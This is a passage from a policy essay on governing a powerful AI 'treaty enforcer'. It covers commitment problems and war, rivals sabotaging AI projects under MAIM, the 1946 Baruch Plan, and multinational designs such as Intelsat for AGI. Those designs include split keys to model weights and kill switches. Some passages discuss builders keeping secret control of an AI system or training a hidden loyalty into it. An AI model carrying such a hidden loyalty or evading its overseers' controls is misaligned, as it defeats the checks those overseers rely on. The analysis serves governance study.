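A made-up example shows how the inability to commit can cause a war. Two states share an income of 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. Today each would have an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each state 10 and give the winner the whole income. A state that fights now can expect half of the 100, minus 10, or 40. An even split would give each state 50, so both prefer it to war.

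Now suppose one of the two states will finish an enforcer in a year and be almost certain to win any war after that. The builder promises to keep splitting the income evenly, but in the second year it could keep everything, and the other state would be too weak to stop it. If the other state expects this, the most it can hope to get from peace is all of the first year's income, which is 10. It does better by attacking at once, which gives it an expected 40. Both states would still prefer the even split, and the builder may be sincere in offering it, but nothing would hold the builder, or its next government, to the offer.

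On Fearon's account, the builder's growing power leads to war only because the builder can't bind itself. If it could, the two states would make the deal however strong it was going to become. Powell (2006) showed that much the same mechanism lies behind both preventive wars, which states fight to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and pre-emptive attacks, which they make to avoid being hit first. In both cases, the problem arises from a large, rapid shift in power. Fearon also discussed bargaining over things that affect future power, such as a strategic hill. An enforcer is like this, because a state that concedes the right to build it will be weaker in every later negotiation.

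An enforcer is meant to solve commitment problems, but building one creates a new commitment problem before the enforcer exists to solve it. Even the finished system can't guarantee the builder's promise if the builder may have kept secret control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful use, and calling the system a treaty enforcer probably wouldn't change that.

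### Steal, strike or hold back

Katzke and Futerman examine what rivals would do about a national race to superintelligence. They accept, for the sake of argument, racers' usual assumptions that the winner gets a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They then argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

A rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that the other side wouldn't respond with a full nuclear strike. It would have to attack before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

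The rival could also steal the weights. If spying works, rivals keep up and the leader loses its lead. But security good enough to prevent spying gives them more reason to attack, and it also tends to concentrate the project at a few sites, which makes it easier to destroy in one strike.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, they might not know about the project because the leader keeps it secret, or they might think they have a good chance of winning themselves. A state that openly offers the world an enforcer can't rely on the first two, and a race close enough to keep rivals hopeful leaves no time for safety work. A builder who wants to avoid war therefore needs to give its rivals some reason to see the project as partly their own.

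Katzke and Futerman base their case for mutual restraint on a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

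The result depends heavily on the lone racer getting only 2. If a state valued winning alone at 12, it would do better to race no matter what its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that this is closer to the real situation because everyone would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would gain supremacy, so both sides race even though they know the technology is unsafe.

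Katzke and Futerman would reply that the winner may lose control of its AI or its democracy, which makes victory worth much less than it seems. But leaders who trust their own engineers might disagree. The paper describes an American government that sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it if America doesn't, and so decides to build it. Verification would change that decision only if it brought the risk of China building superintelligence below 10%. A builder confident enough to offer the world an enforcer probably thinks its own risk of losing control is low, so verification would have to reduce the risk from rivals even further.

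### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to interfere and want to use this as a deterrent. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each great power knows that the others will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for AI dominance. Rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, as a last resort, broader hostilities. Expecting this response should deter each power from starting such a project.

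The proposal is meant to make sabotage safer than uncontrolled attacks. Governments would tell each other in advance what they would respond to and how. They would avoid hardening their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and they would gradually replace spying with agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an intelligence recursion the clearest example of something that should trigger sabotage.

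MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this red line is hard to see and comes very late. AI companies automate their research gradually, so there may never be a day when they clearly cross it. Better general programming ability also improves AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. MIRI finds the proposal partly circular, because states are supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the same problem.

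Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act, and that deterrence has never needed exact red lines. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but it doesn't fully answer MIRI, because an attack on a power grid is obvious and a recursion may look like ordinary work at an AI company.

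MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can notice tampering and return to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Threatening a delay may not deter a state that hopes for world domination, so rivals would also have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to start a war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a state gains little by giving in, because stopping its project leaves it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged.

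Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help even if it only causes delay. It would force the leader to spend money on protection, and a leader that kept hardening its sites and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and doubts that it has the clear red line and reliable retaliation that make nuclear deterrence stable. Hendrycks and Khoja reject such comparisons. They say MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because the rival attacks the project before it can succeed.

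Critics also fear that a state acting on poor intelligence might attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without MAIM. That is probably true, but they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which could make mistaken attacks more common.

An enforcer makes the timing problem worse. Rivals will feel safe during construction only if they can still disable the project, but the strongest kind of enforcer must be able to survive attack once it is finished. At some point rivals must therefore lose the ability to disable it, and a rival with doubts has a strong reason to strike just before that happens.

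### When a rival would accept: an illustration

A simple calculation shows what a builder would have to offer a rival. The numbers are invented, and only how they affect one another matters. Let *C* be what an honest treaty is worth to the rival, *S* what the rival gets if the builder misuses the enforcer to subjugate the rival, and *F* what it gets by refusing or obstructing the project. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the builder will misuse the enforcer.

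Accepting is then worth (1 − *q*)*C* + *qS*, and refusing is worth *F*. As long as *C* is greater than *S*, the rival should accept only if

*q* ≤ (*C* − *F*) / (*C* − *S*).

| Situation | *C* | *F* | *S* | Highest acceptable *q* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Refusing is almost as good as the treaty | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The rival keeps some recourse against misuse | 100 | 60 | 50 | 0.8 |
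| The same recourse weakens the enforcer | 80 | 60 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Refusing would be disastrous | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

In the starting case, the rival can tolerate a surprisingly high 40% chance of betrayal because refusing is worth only 60. Perhaps refusing means an arms race. A rival that is safe and prosperous without the treaty has much more to lose, and will refuse unless the chance of betrayal is 10% or less.

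MAIM affects *F*. If a rival can reliably sabotage the project, refusing becomes more attractive, and the rival can demand better safeguards before it signs. If sabotage only causes delays, its bargaining position is weaker. A builder might exploit this by announcing that it will finish the system with or without a treaty. Refusing would then look disastrous, and the rival might accept a system it believes is probably rigged. But the announcement would also give the rival a strong reason to attack while it still could.

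Remedies that don't rely on threats work by lowering *q* or raising *S*. Promises do little to lower *q*, because of the commitment problem. Inspecting the weights, checking the hardware and building the system jointly could lower *q* if they made misuse harder to carry out or easier to detect. A rival can raise *S* by keeping something it could use against a treacherous builder, such as nuclear submarines or an off-switch it controls.

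Recourse makes the treaty less valuable, because a member that can resist unjust enforcement can also resist just enforcement. In the table, recourse is still worth having when it reduces the treaty's value from 100 to 80. With these numbers, the rival would be more willing to sign with recourse than without it unless the treaty's value fell below about 67.

*S* also depends on how strong the enforcer is. If the enforcer can only monitor, *S* might be 65. That is more than the 60 the rival gets by refusing, so the rival should accept even if it is certain of some cheating. If the enforcer can overpower every state, *S* may be close to zero, and the rival will want far stronger evidence that the builder can't misuse it.

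The calculation treats misuse as all or nothing and *q* as a fixed number. But a builder is more likely to misuse the system if the victims can't respond, so removing a rival's ability to respond would probably raise *q* as well as lower *S*. A rival that disarms before the safeguards work is therefore worse off in two ways, and a builder that gives up control before its rivals disarm takes a similar risk. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1946.

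## The order of handover: the atomic control plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up and hand its bomb plants to an international agency. No other state has come as close to giving away a weapon that might have let it dominate the rest. The talks broke down over who should give up what first, though many historians doubt that either side wanted them to succeed.

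The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. A committee under Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to prepare an American position. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their proposals appeared in March and are known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

### An owner instead of an inspector

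The consultants began by studying inspection and unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains that the work needed for a power station and for a bomb is much the same until a late stage, so an inspector would have to prove what a country intended to do with its material. It cites an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments and accounts. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want such a job, or that an inspector could find a factory that worked on a principle unknown to him.

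The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Giving the Authority all the dangerous work would make cheating much easier to recognise, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever it said the uranium was for.

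Part of the plan depended on the Authority supplying national power stations with "denatured" fuel, which supposedly nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that people believed this at the time, but that it isn't technically possible. The consultants made this mistake despite having unlimited access to the American programme, which is a reason to be wary of any handover that relies on one untested safeguard.

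### Spreading the plants

A country might seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants admitted that a UN guard could be little more than a token against the host's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to create what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on their own. The Authority would also keep stocks small and choose designs that were hard to convert to military use. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. The seizure would alert other countries, which could use that time to prepare.

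But this balance would exist only at the end of the process. All the important plants would be in the United States until the Authority had built others elsewhere, which would take years. The consultants assured Americans that this would leave their country in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point. The government published the report, so Soviet officials could read the same assurance.

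Spreading the plants would also have worried the Americans. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. Once the Authority had built plants around the world and the basic information was widely known, a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared secretly. This estimate comes from *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the speech presenting the official US proposal. A plant on Soviet soil would have protected the Soviet Union against American treachery, but it would also have shortened the time the Soviets needed to build a bomb.

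### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States, gave that speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The UN Charter let each of the five great powers veto action by the Security Council, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in cases where a country had broken its atomic promises.

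He proposed to carry out the plan in stages that the Authority's charter would fix in advance. An early task would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and the members had agreed on punishments for violations.

Acheson's committee had allowed for the delay before Baruch did, writing that the original plan didn't require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the offer, or even when the Authority opened. The committee also outlined a gradual release of secrets, beginning with what other countries needed to understand the proposals. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was founded, industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the first release might save a capable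 rival up to a year out of five.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a UN *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). It would have banned atomic bombs and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko added in July that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

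| | American plan | Soviet plan of June 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early step | The Authority surveys every country's uranium | Countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks |
| What the United States still has afterwards | Bombs, plants, engineers and secret designs | Plants, engineers and secret designs |
| What the Soviet Union still has afterwards | A bomb programme that outsiders have begun to locate | A secret bomb programme that no outsider is inspecting |
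| What comes later | The United States gives up its bombs | Countries work out a system of control |

The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the change using cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. But placing the inspectors under the Security Council would have given the Soviet Union a veto over any action on their findings.

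On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show Gromyko complaining that the American plan would postpone a ban indefinitely. He wanted countries to ban the bomb at once and work out controls afterwards. By then the plan already had no chance of being adopted, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy.

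### Could a different order have worked?

In July 1946 Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, explained the Soviet objection to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little.

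The survey would also have been impossible to undo, because the Soviet Union couldn't make foreigners forget where its mines and plants were. At the time, American planners had great difficulty choosing targets for an air attack on the Soviet Union because they had so little of the intelligence that a survey might have supplied. But a country that destroys its bombs can build more as long as it has the plants and the engineers. The American order therefore put an irreversible Soviet step before a largely reversible American one.

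The Soviet order was no fairer. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Under Gromyko's draft, the United States would have destroyed all its atomic weapons in return for a promise that nobody could check, while a much larger Soviet army remained in Europe.

In December 1945, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky had proposed a less rigid sequence, in which a new stage could begin before the previous one had finished. On the same principle, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day the first surveyors entered the Soviet Union, and perhaps put its existing bombs under joint guard. The Americans would then have given something up at the start, and it would have been harder for them to take the survey's findings and withdraw from the plan.

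Suppose the two sides had gone further and traded in small steps. The United States has 50 bombs, the Soviet Union divides its territory into ten regions, and the Americans destroy five bombs for each region that opens. Neither side could lose much in the first exchange, but the Soviet Union would open its emptiest regions first, and the Americans would start by scrapping their worst bombs. After nine exchanges, the last region could still contain the entire Soviet programme, and the last five bombs could still destroy five cities. If the final exchange were simultaneous, neither side would have to go first, but each would still have to trust that the other had hidden nothing.

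*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left the order of most steps to the negotiators, on the grounds that it would decide whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. The exception was control of raw materials, which had to come first because everything else depended on it. Because this step could not be moved and exposed the Soviet Union most, any concession on timing would have had to come from the American side, most obviously by ending bomb production early.

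Even a generous American schedule would not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb would also have shown them what to attack in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. A better order of handover could have made the deal much fairer, but probably no order would have fully satisfied both sides.

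### Whether either side wanted a deal

The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Baruch's motives are less clear. The historian Shane Maddock considers his version an obvious propaganda ploy, while other accounts suggest that he wanted to do more than present someone else's report, to protect the United States if the plan failed, and to keep private companies in the industry. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and expected the American monopoly to last for years.

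Historians agree more about Stalin, and most think he was unlikely to have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Holloway's cables show Stalin and Molotov working carefully on their proposals, but Holloway doesn't think this means they believed agreement was possible or even desirable. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

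If neither government wanted an agreement, the failure of the talks is weak evidence that the sequencing problem is insoluble. The problem may have been only the most respectable reason for refusing. But it may also help to explain why neither government wanted an agreement, since each had good grounds for thinking that the other would exploit any head start. Stalin also had little to lose by refusing, because he expected to have his own bomb soon. Even two governments that wanted an agreement would have had to solve the sequencing problem.

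### What differs with an AI enforcer

Nobody can copy fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, so the United States would have had no plutonium left if it had handed it all over. The builder of an AI enforcer can hand over the model's weights and still keep an identical set. Chips are more like plutonium than weights are, so an AI version of the Authority would probably have to own chips as well as models.

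The year of warning would also disappear, because soldiers who seized a data centre running the enforcer might be able to use it the same day. Current proposals to spread data centres among countries therefore also need a way to lock the weights.

In both the atomic and the AI case, know-how stays with the people who have it. The consultants wanted to end the American advantage by eventually making atomic knowledge widely available. This would be safe because nobody can make a bomb without uranium, which would be tightly controlled. Publishing the methods behind an AI enforcer would be safe only if chips were controlled as tightly.

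Uranium had few other uses in 1946, whereas companies worldwide use AI chips for ordinary business. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring diminishing returns once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point at which extending a lead stops mattering. A state that opened its networks to an enforcer before the builder gave up control could therefore lose more than the Soviet Union would have lost through a survey. Gradually replacing both sides' systems with a shared one might make each step smaller.

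The argument about the veto would also matter more. In 1946 the veto probably had little strategic value, because the only real way to punish a great power was war, and no voting rule could prevent or compel war. An enforcer able to overpower any state could carry out the punishment itself, so a veto over its actions would give a state real protection if the enforcer obeyed the vote.

The plan differs most from an AI enforcer in who would have judged violations. The United States would have supplied the Authority with plants and knowledge, but staff recruited from many countries would have run it under the supervision of a UN body. The Soviets were still suspicious, and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, the physicist who had urged his delegation to take verification more seriously, expected any such organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". But Soviet engineers could have worked in the plants,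 read the same instruments as their American colleagues and disputed the Americans' conclusions. An AI enforcer would do much of the judging itself, and its builder would have trained it to do so. Adding foreign staff after the handover would do little to change that, so other countries would want their own people in the project while the enforcer was still being built.

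## Multinational development projects

Under the 1946 plan, foreign staff would have arrived after Americans had done the inventing. In a multinational development project, several governments own the work from the start. They share the cost, send engineers and vote on what to build. Formally, the members hold the builder's advantage jointly, but how much of it each one has depends on who gets the votes, the machines and the jobs. Countries outside the project still face a builder, which is now a group of governments and so larger than a single country.

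### CERN, the F-35 and MAGIC

People often call a multinational AI project a "CERN for AI". European governments jointly funded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Frontier AI is becoming expensive in the same way. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that rivals can share CERN because its physics has little military use. Frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset, and the risk of theft is very high.

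The same paper's preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid for different levels of access. An AI version would keep its computing clusters on American soil, and American security agencies would guard them. Washington would probably consult its allies without giving them votes. The allies could threaten to leave, which would give them some influence because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate parts of the chip supply chain. They would have much less influence once enough chips were in American data centres. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb. Consultation alone would leave nearly all of the builder's advantage with the United States.

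Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set compute limit. Member states would make cloud companies block training runs above that limit everywhere else. The consortium would work in one extremely secure facility, or perhaps a few, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Any country could join and share in the benefits, such as new medicines, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Those researchers would have to promise not to do similar work after leaving.

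A ban on outside training would limit the use of know-how from the project more than shared ownership could. A former employee might remember how to build an enforcer but have nowhere legal to train one. The ban would weaken as better algorithms let people do more with less compute, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute limit over time. If vetting kept out some members' researchers, those members would have to trust the members whose researchers got in. The proposal leaves aside how to get governments to agree to the ban.

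### How Intelsat spread control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is an example of a leading country sharing a strategic technology and later giving up majority control of it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a global satellite network that would win the United States prestige and influence, especially in developing countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company under government supervision, to set up the network with other countries.

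American officials first thought COMSAT might make a separate deal with each country. European governments formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation, according to Pelton's *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025). Intelsat was founded in August 1964 and had eleven original member countries, by the count in COMSAT (1978).

The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) allotted votes in proportion to each member's expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60%. Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone, although members with another 8.5 votes had to be present for a meeting to be held. On fourteen important matters, it needed 12.5 votes from other members. Those members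 had about 40 votes in total, so they could block a decision only if members with more than about 27.5 of those votes withheld their support.

The voting rules were looser for building the first satellites. If the members hadn't agreed on a budget, a contract, a launch or the type of satellite after 60 days, 8.5 extra votes were enough. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. The allies therefore had the least power over the decisions that most affected what Intelsat built. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

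COMSAT also managed the system. It had ordered the first satellite from an American company, Hughes Aircraft, before Intelsat existed. Pelton recalls that his boss, John Johnson, was both a vice president of COMSAT and chair of the Intelsat committee that supervised the company.

Know-how did spread among Intelsat's members, who had free access to inventions and technical data. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to divide contracts in proportion to members' stakes. American companies dominated at first, but European companies won contracts for ground stations and satellite parts. Pelton traces Europe's Ariane rockets to its wish to sell launches to Intelsat.

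Control spread too, because the 1964 agreement was temporary and obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent terms. Those terms took effect in 1973, four years after Intelsat achieved global coverage. They capped the American vote at 40%, gave Intelsat itself the job of managing the system after a transition lasting until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional networks. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

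Forethought considers this a proof of concept, and it does show that a dominant country can accept a deadline for sharing power and keep to it. But American officials expected their lead to shrink anyway, tried to make the temporary terms last as long as possible, and by 1973 already had the kind of network they wanted. The builder of an enforcer might instead become stronger during the temporary period and not need anyone's agreement by the time of the conference. It might also be able to use the enforcer to disarm a member that complained, which Intelsat's American managers couldn't do with a telephone satellite.

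### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the Forethought proposal discussed earlier, for an international AI project he calls "Intelsat for AGI". The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to make it easier for China to join later.

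The project would hire one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they could otherwise manage. Members would stop training their own frontier models for AI research. Non-members that also refrained from frontier training would be "in good standing" and would get cheap access to restricted models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. As with Intelsat, the terms would be temporary, and new ones would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

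| Shareholder | Shares out of 100 | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear for non-members |
| Other investors that join | 23 | Countries yes, companies no |

With 52 votes out of 100, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. It would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders for major decisions, such as which company to hire, what principles to train into the model, when to deploy it and whether to amend the treaty.

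The United States would need almost 15 more votes to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders have 15 in total, so it would need nearly all of those votes or some help from newer members. It would also need at least five of the other founders to reach six founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, even with only 7 or 8% of the votes between them. The United States could block one by itself, since everyone else combined would have only 48 votes.

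The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix has a weaker rule, which requires two-thirds of the votes but doesn't mention two-thirds of the founders. Companies may buy some of the last 23 shares, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought 22, only 78 voting shares would remain, and the United States would hold 52 of them, exactly two-thirds. It could then make every major decision alone, including rewriting the treaty. If the 10 shares for countries in good standing also carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12.

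The same problem could arise on the first day. The project would sell the 23 shares in stages, and until somebody bought them, the United States might again have 52 votes out of 77. During that time, the members would be choosing the company and writing the model's principles.

MacAskill almost certainly doesn't intend this, since he says the rules for major decisions are supposed to meaningfully constrain American power, and his main text includes the founders' vote. The draft leaves open whether voteless and unsold shares count towards the total. Negotiators could fix this with one sentence, preferably by restoring the founders' vote, which protects the smaller members however the shares are distributed.

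### Splitting the key to the weights

The other founders' votes are of little use if the United States can take the model and ignore them. Forethought's proposal would therefore encrypt the weights so that they could be unlocked only if six of the nine founders agreed. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026), a copy of the proposal with footnotes, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

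The method is easiest to see with two holders. Suppose the secret key is the number 7. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six holders, use a curve that takes six points to pin down:

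*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key and the other coefficients are random. Each of the nine founders gets one point. Real systems use a special whole-number arithmetic so that five points reveal nothing about the key. Three founders could lose their points without locking everyone out, and any four could keep the weights locked by refusing to help. Six founders could unlock the weights without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file. Anyone who created the key alone could secretly keep a copy, so the founders would have to generate it together.

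Key-sharing protects weights in storage, but the chips need the decrypted weights whenever the model is running and throughout the months of training. Soldiers who seized a data centre while the enforcer was running wouldn't need six founders to supply the key, because the weights would already be decrypted. Specialised hardware can hide weights from the people who operate it, but a host state could take as long as it needed to dismantle the chips.

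### The host state

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and the other half in one or more of the other founding countries. If all eight of the others shared their half equally, each would have about 6%. The 1946 plan relied on a rough balance between the plants in different countries, but here, if the United States seized the compute on its territory, it would have about eight times as much as any other founder. The others could match it only if they all acted together and had a working copy of the model.

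MacAskill's remedy is to give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches. If a switch worked by sending a command to stop, the host could defeat it by cutting the cable. A better switch would make the chips stop unless they kept receiving permission to continue, so cutting the cable would shut them down.

But a switch like this makes the system fragile. Suppose each of the nine leaders had a 2% chance in any year of stopping the system by mistake, under pressure or to protect a friend. The chance that at least one did so would be about 17% a year (1 − 0.98⁹). States that had disarmed because they trusted the enforcer would be unprotected while it was off. Requiring three leaders to act together would prevent most accidents, but it would give a host more time to copy the weights.

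MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse to accept foreign kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. Under this version, the United States would lose more by betraying the other founders, but it could still do so because it would keep its own chips after they had destroyed theirs.

A host country can also interfere without sending soldiers. Its courts can demand records, and its laws can stop engineers from sharing what they know with foreign colleagues. Intelsat had a mild version of this problem because American export rules made it hard for the organisation to get technical information from military satellite systems.

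### What members gain and outsiders don't

MacAskill designed his project to build AGI for general use. If its members used it to build an enforcer, the six channels would look quite different to them than to outsiders.

| Channel | Another founder, such as Germany | China, if it stays outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know-how and sister models | Its engineers can learn the work, and it co-owns the models | It can use restricted models but doesn't learn how to build them |
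| Hidden loyalty | Its staff can look for one during training | All nine founders might welcome a loyalty to the coalition |
| Rules and how the system reads them | It can block changes with three other founders | It has no vote |
| Data centres, keys and updates | It holds part of the key and a kill switch | It holds nothing |
| Secrets the enforcer collects | It can help decide who reads the logs | Its secrets may reach nine governments |
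| Interval before handover | It takes part from the first day | The interval lasts as long as the coalition likes |

Germany's position is clearly better than if the United States built the enforcer alone, but most of its gains depend on German staff seeing the training data and following the training as it happens. Although the project would legally own the models, the company it hired would know how they worked, and that company would probably be American, as Hughes was. Without access to the training, Germany would own a share of models it didn't understand.

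Members would vote on when to deploy a model, but a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it to anyone. To close the interval before handover, the treaty would also have to count internal use as deployment.

From China's point of view, the coalition is just a larger builder. The draft treaty bars the system from being loyal to any single country or person, but a system loyal to all nine founders would comply, and inspectors from the member countries would have little reason to object. The commitment problem makes the promise to respect China's sovereignty hard to believe, even when nine governments make it.

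A coalition might alarm China more than the United States would alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) observes that outsiders might preserve the balance of power by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. Such threats would be less likely to work against a coalition that had more military power and the whole chip supply chain. The project would also seek a decisive lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China doesn't yet seem to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if Americans keep describing a race. An American-led project with training runs ten times the usual size would give China a good reason to race.

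*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, on the other hand, argues that a joint project is less likely to launch a surprise attack, because one leader would find it hard to persuade several allies and companies in secret. The members would also have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and they could pass some of this information on to China. China might therefore reasonably think that a coalition is less likely than a single country to misuse an enforcer, but that China would be more helpless if the coalition did.

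Joining later as an ordinary member would help China only a little. If it bought all 23 shares open to new investors and received its part of the 10 reserved shares (about 0.9 if every country qualified), it would have about 24 votes. Blocking a major decision takes more than 33, and China wouldn't count as one of the nine founders. It therefore couldn't stop the founders from changing the enforcer's rules, even if it paid for almost a quarter of the project.

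### Why not include everyone?

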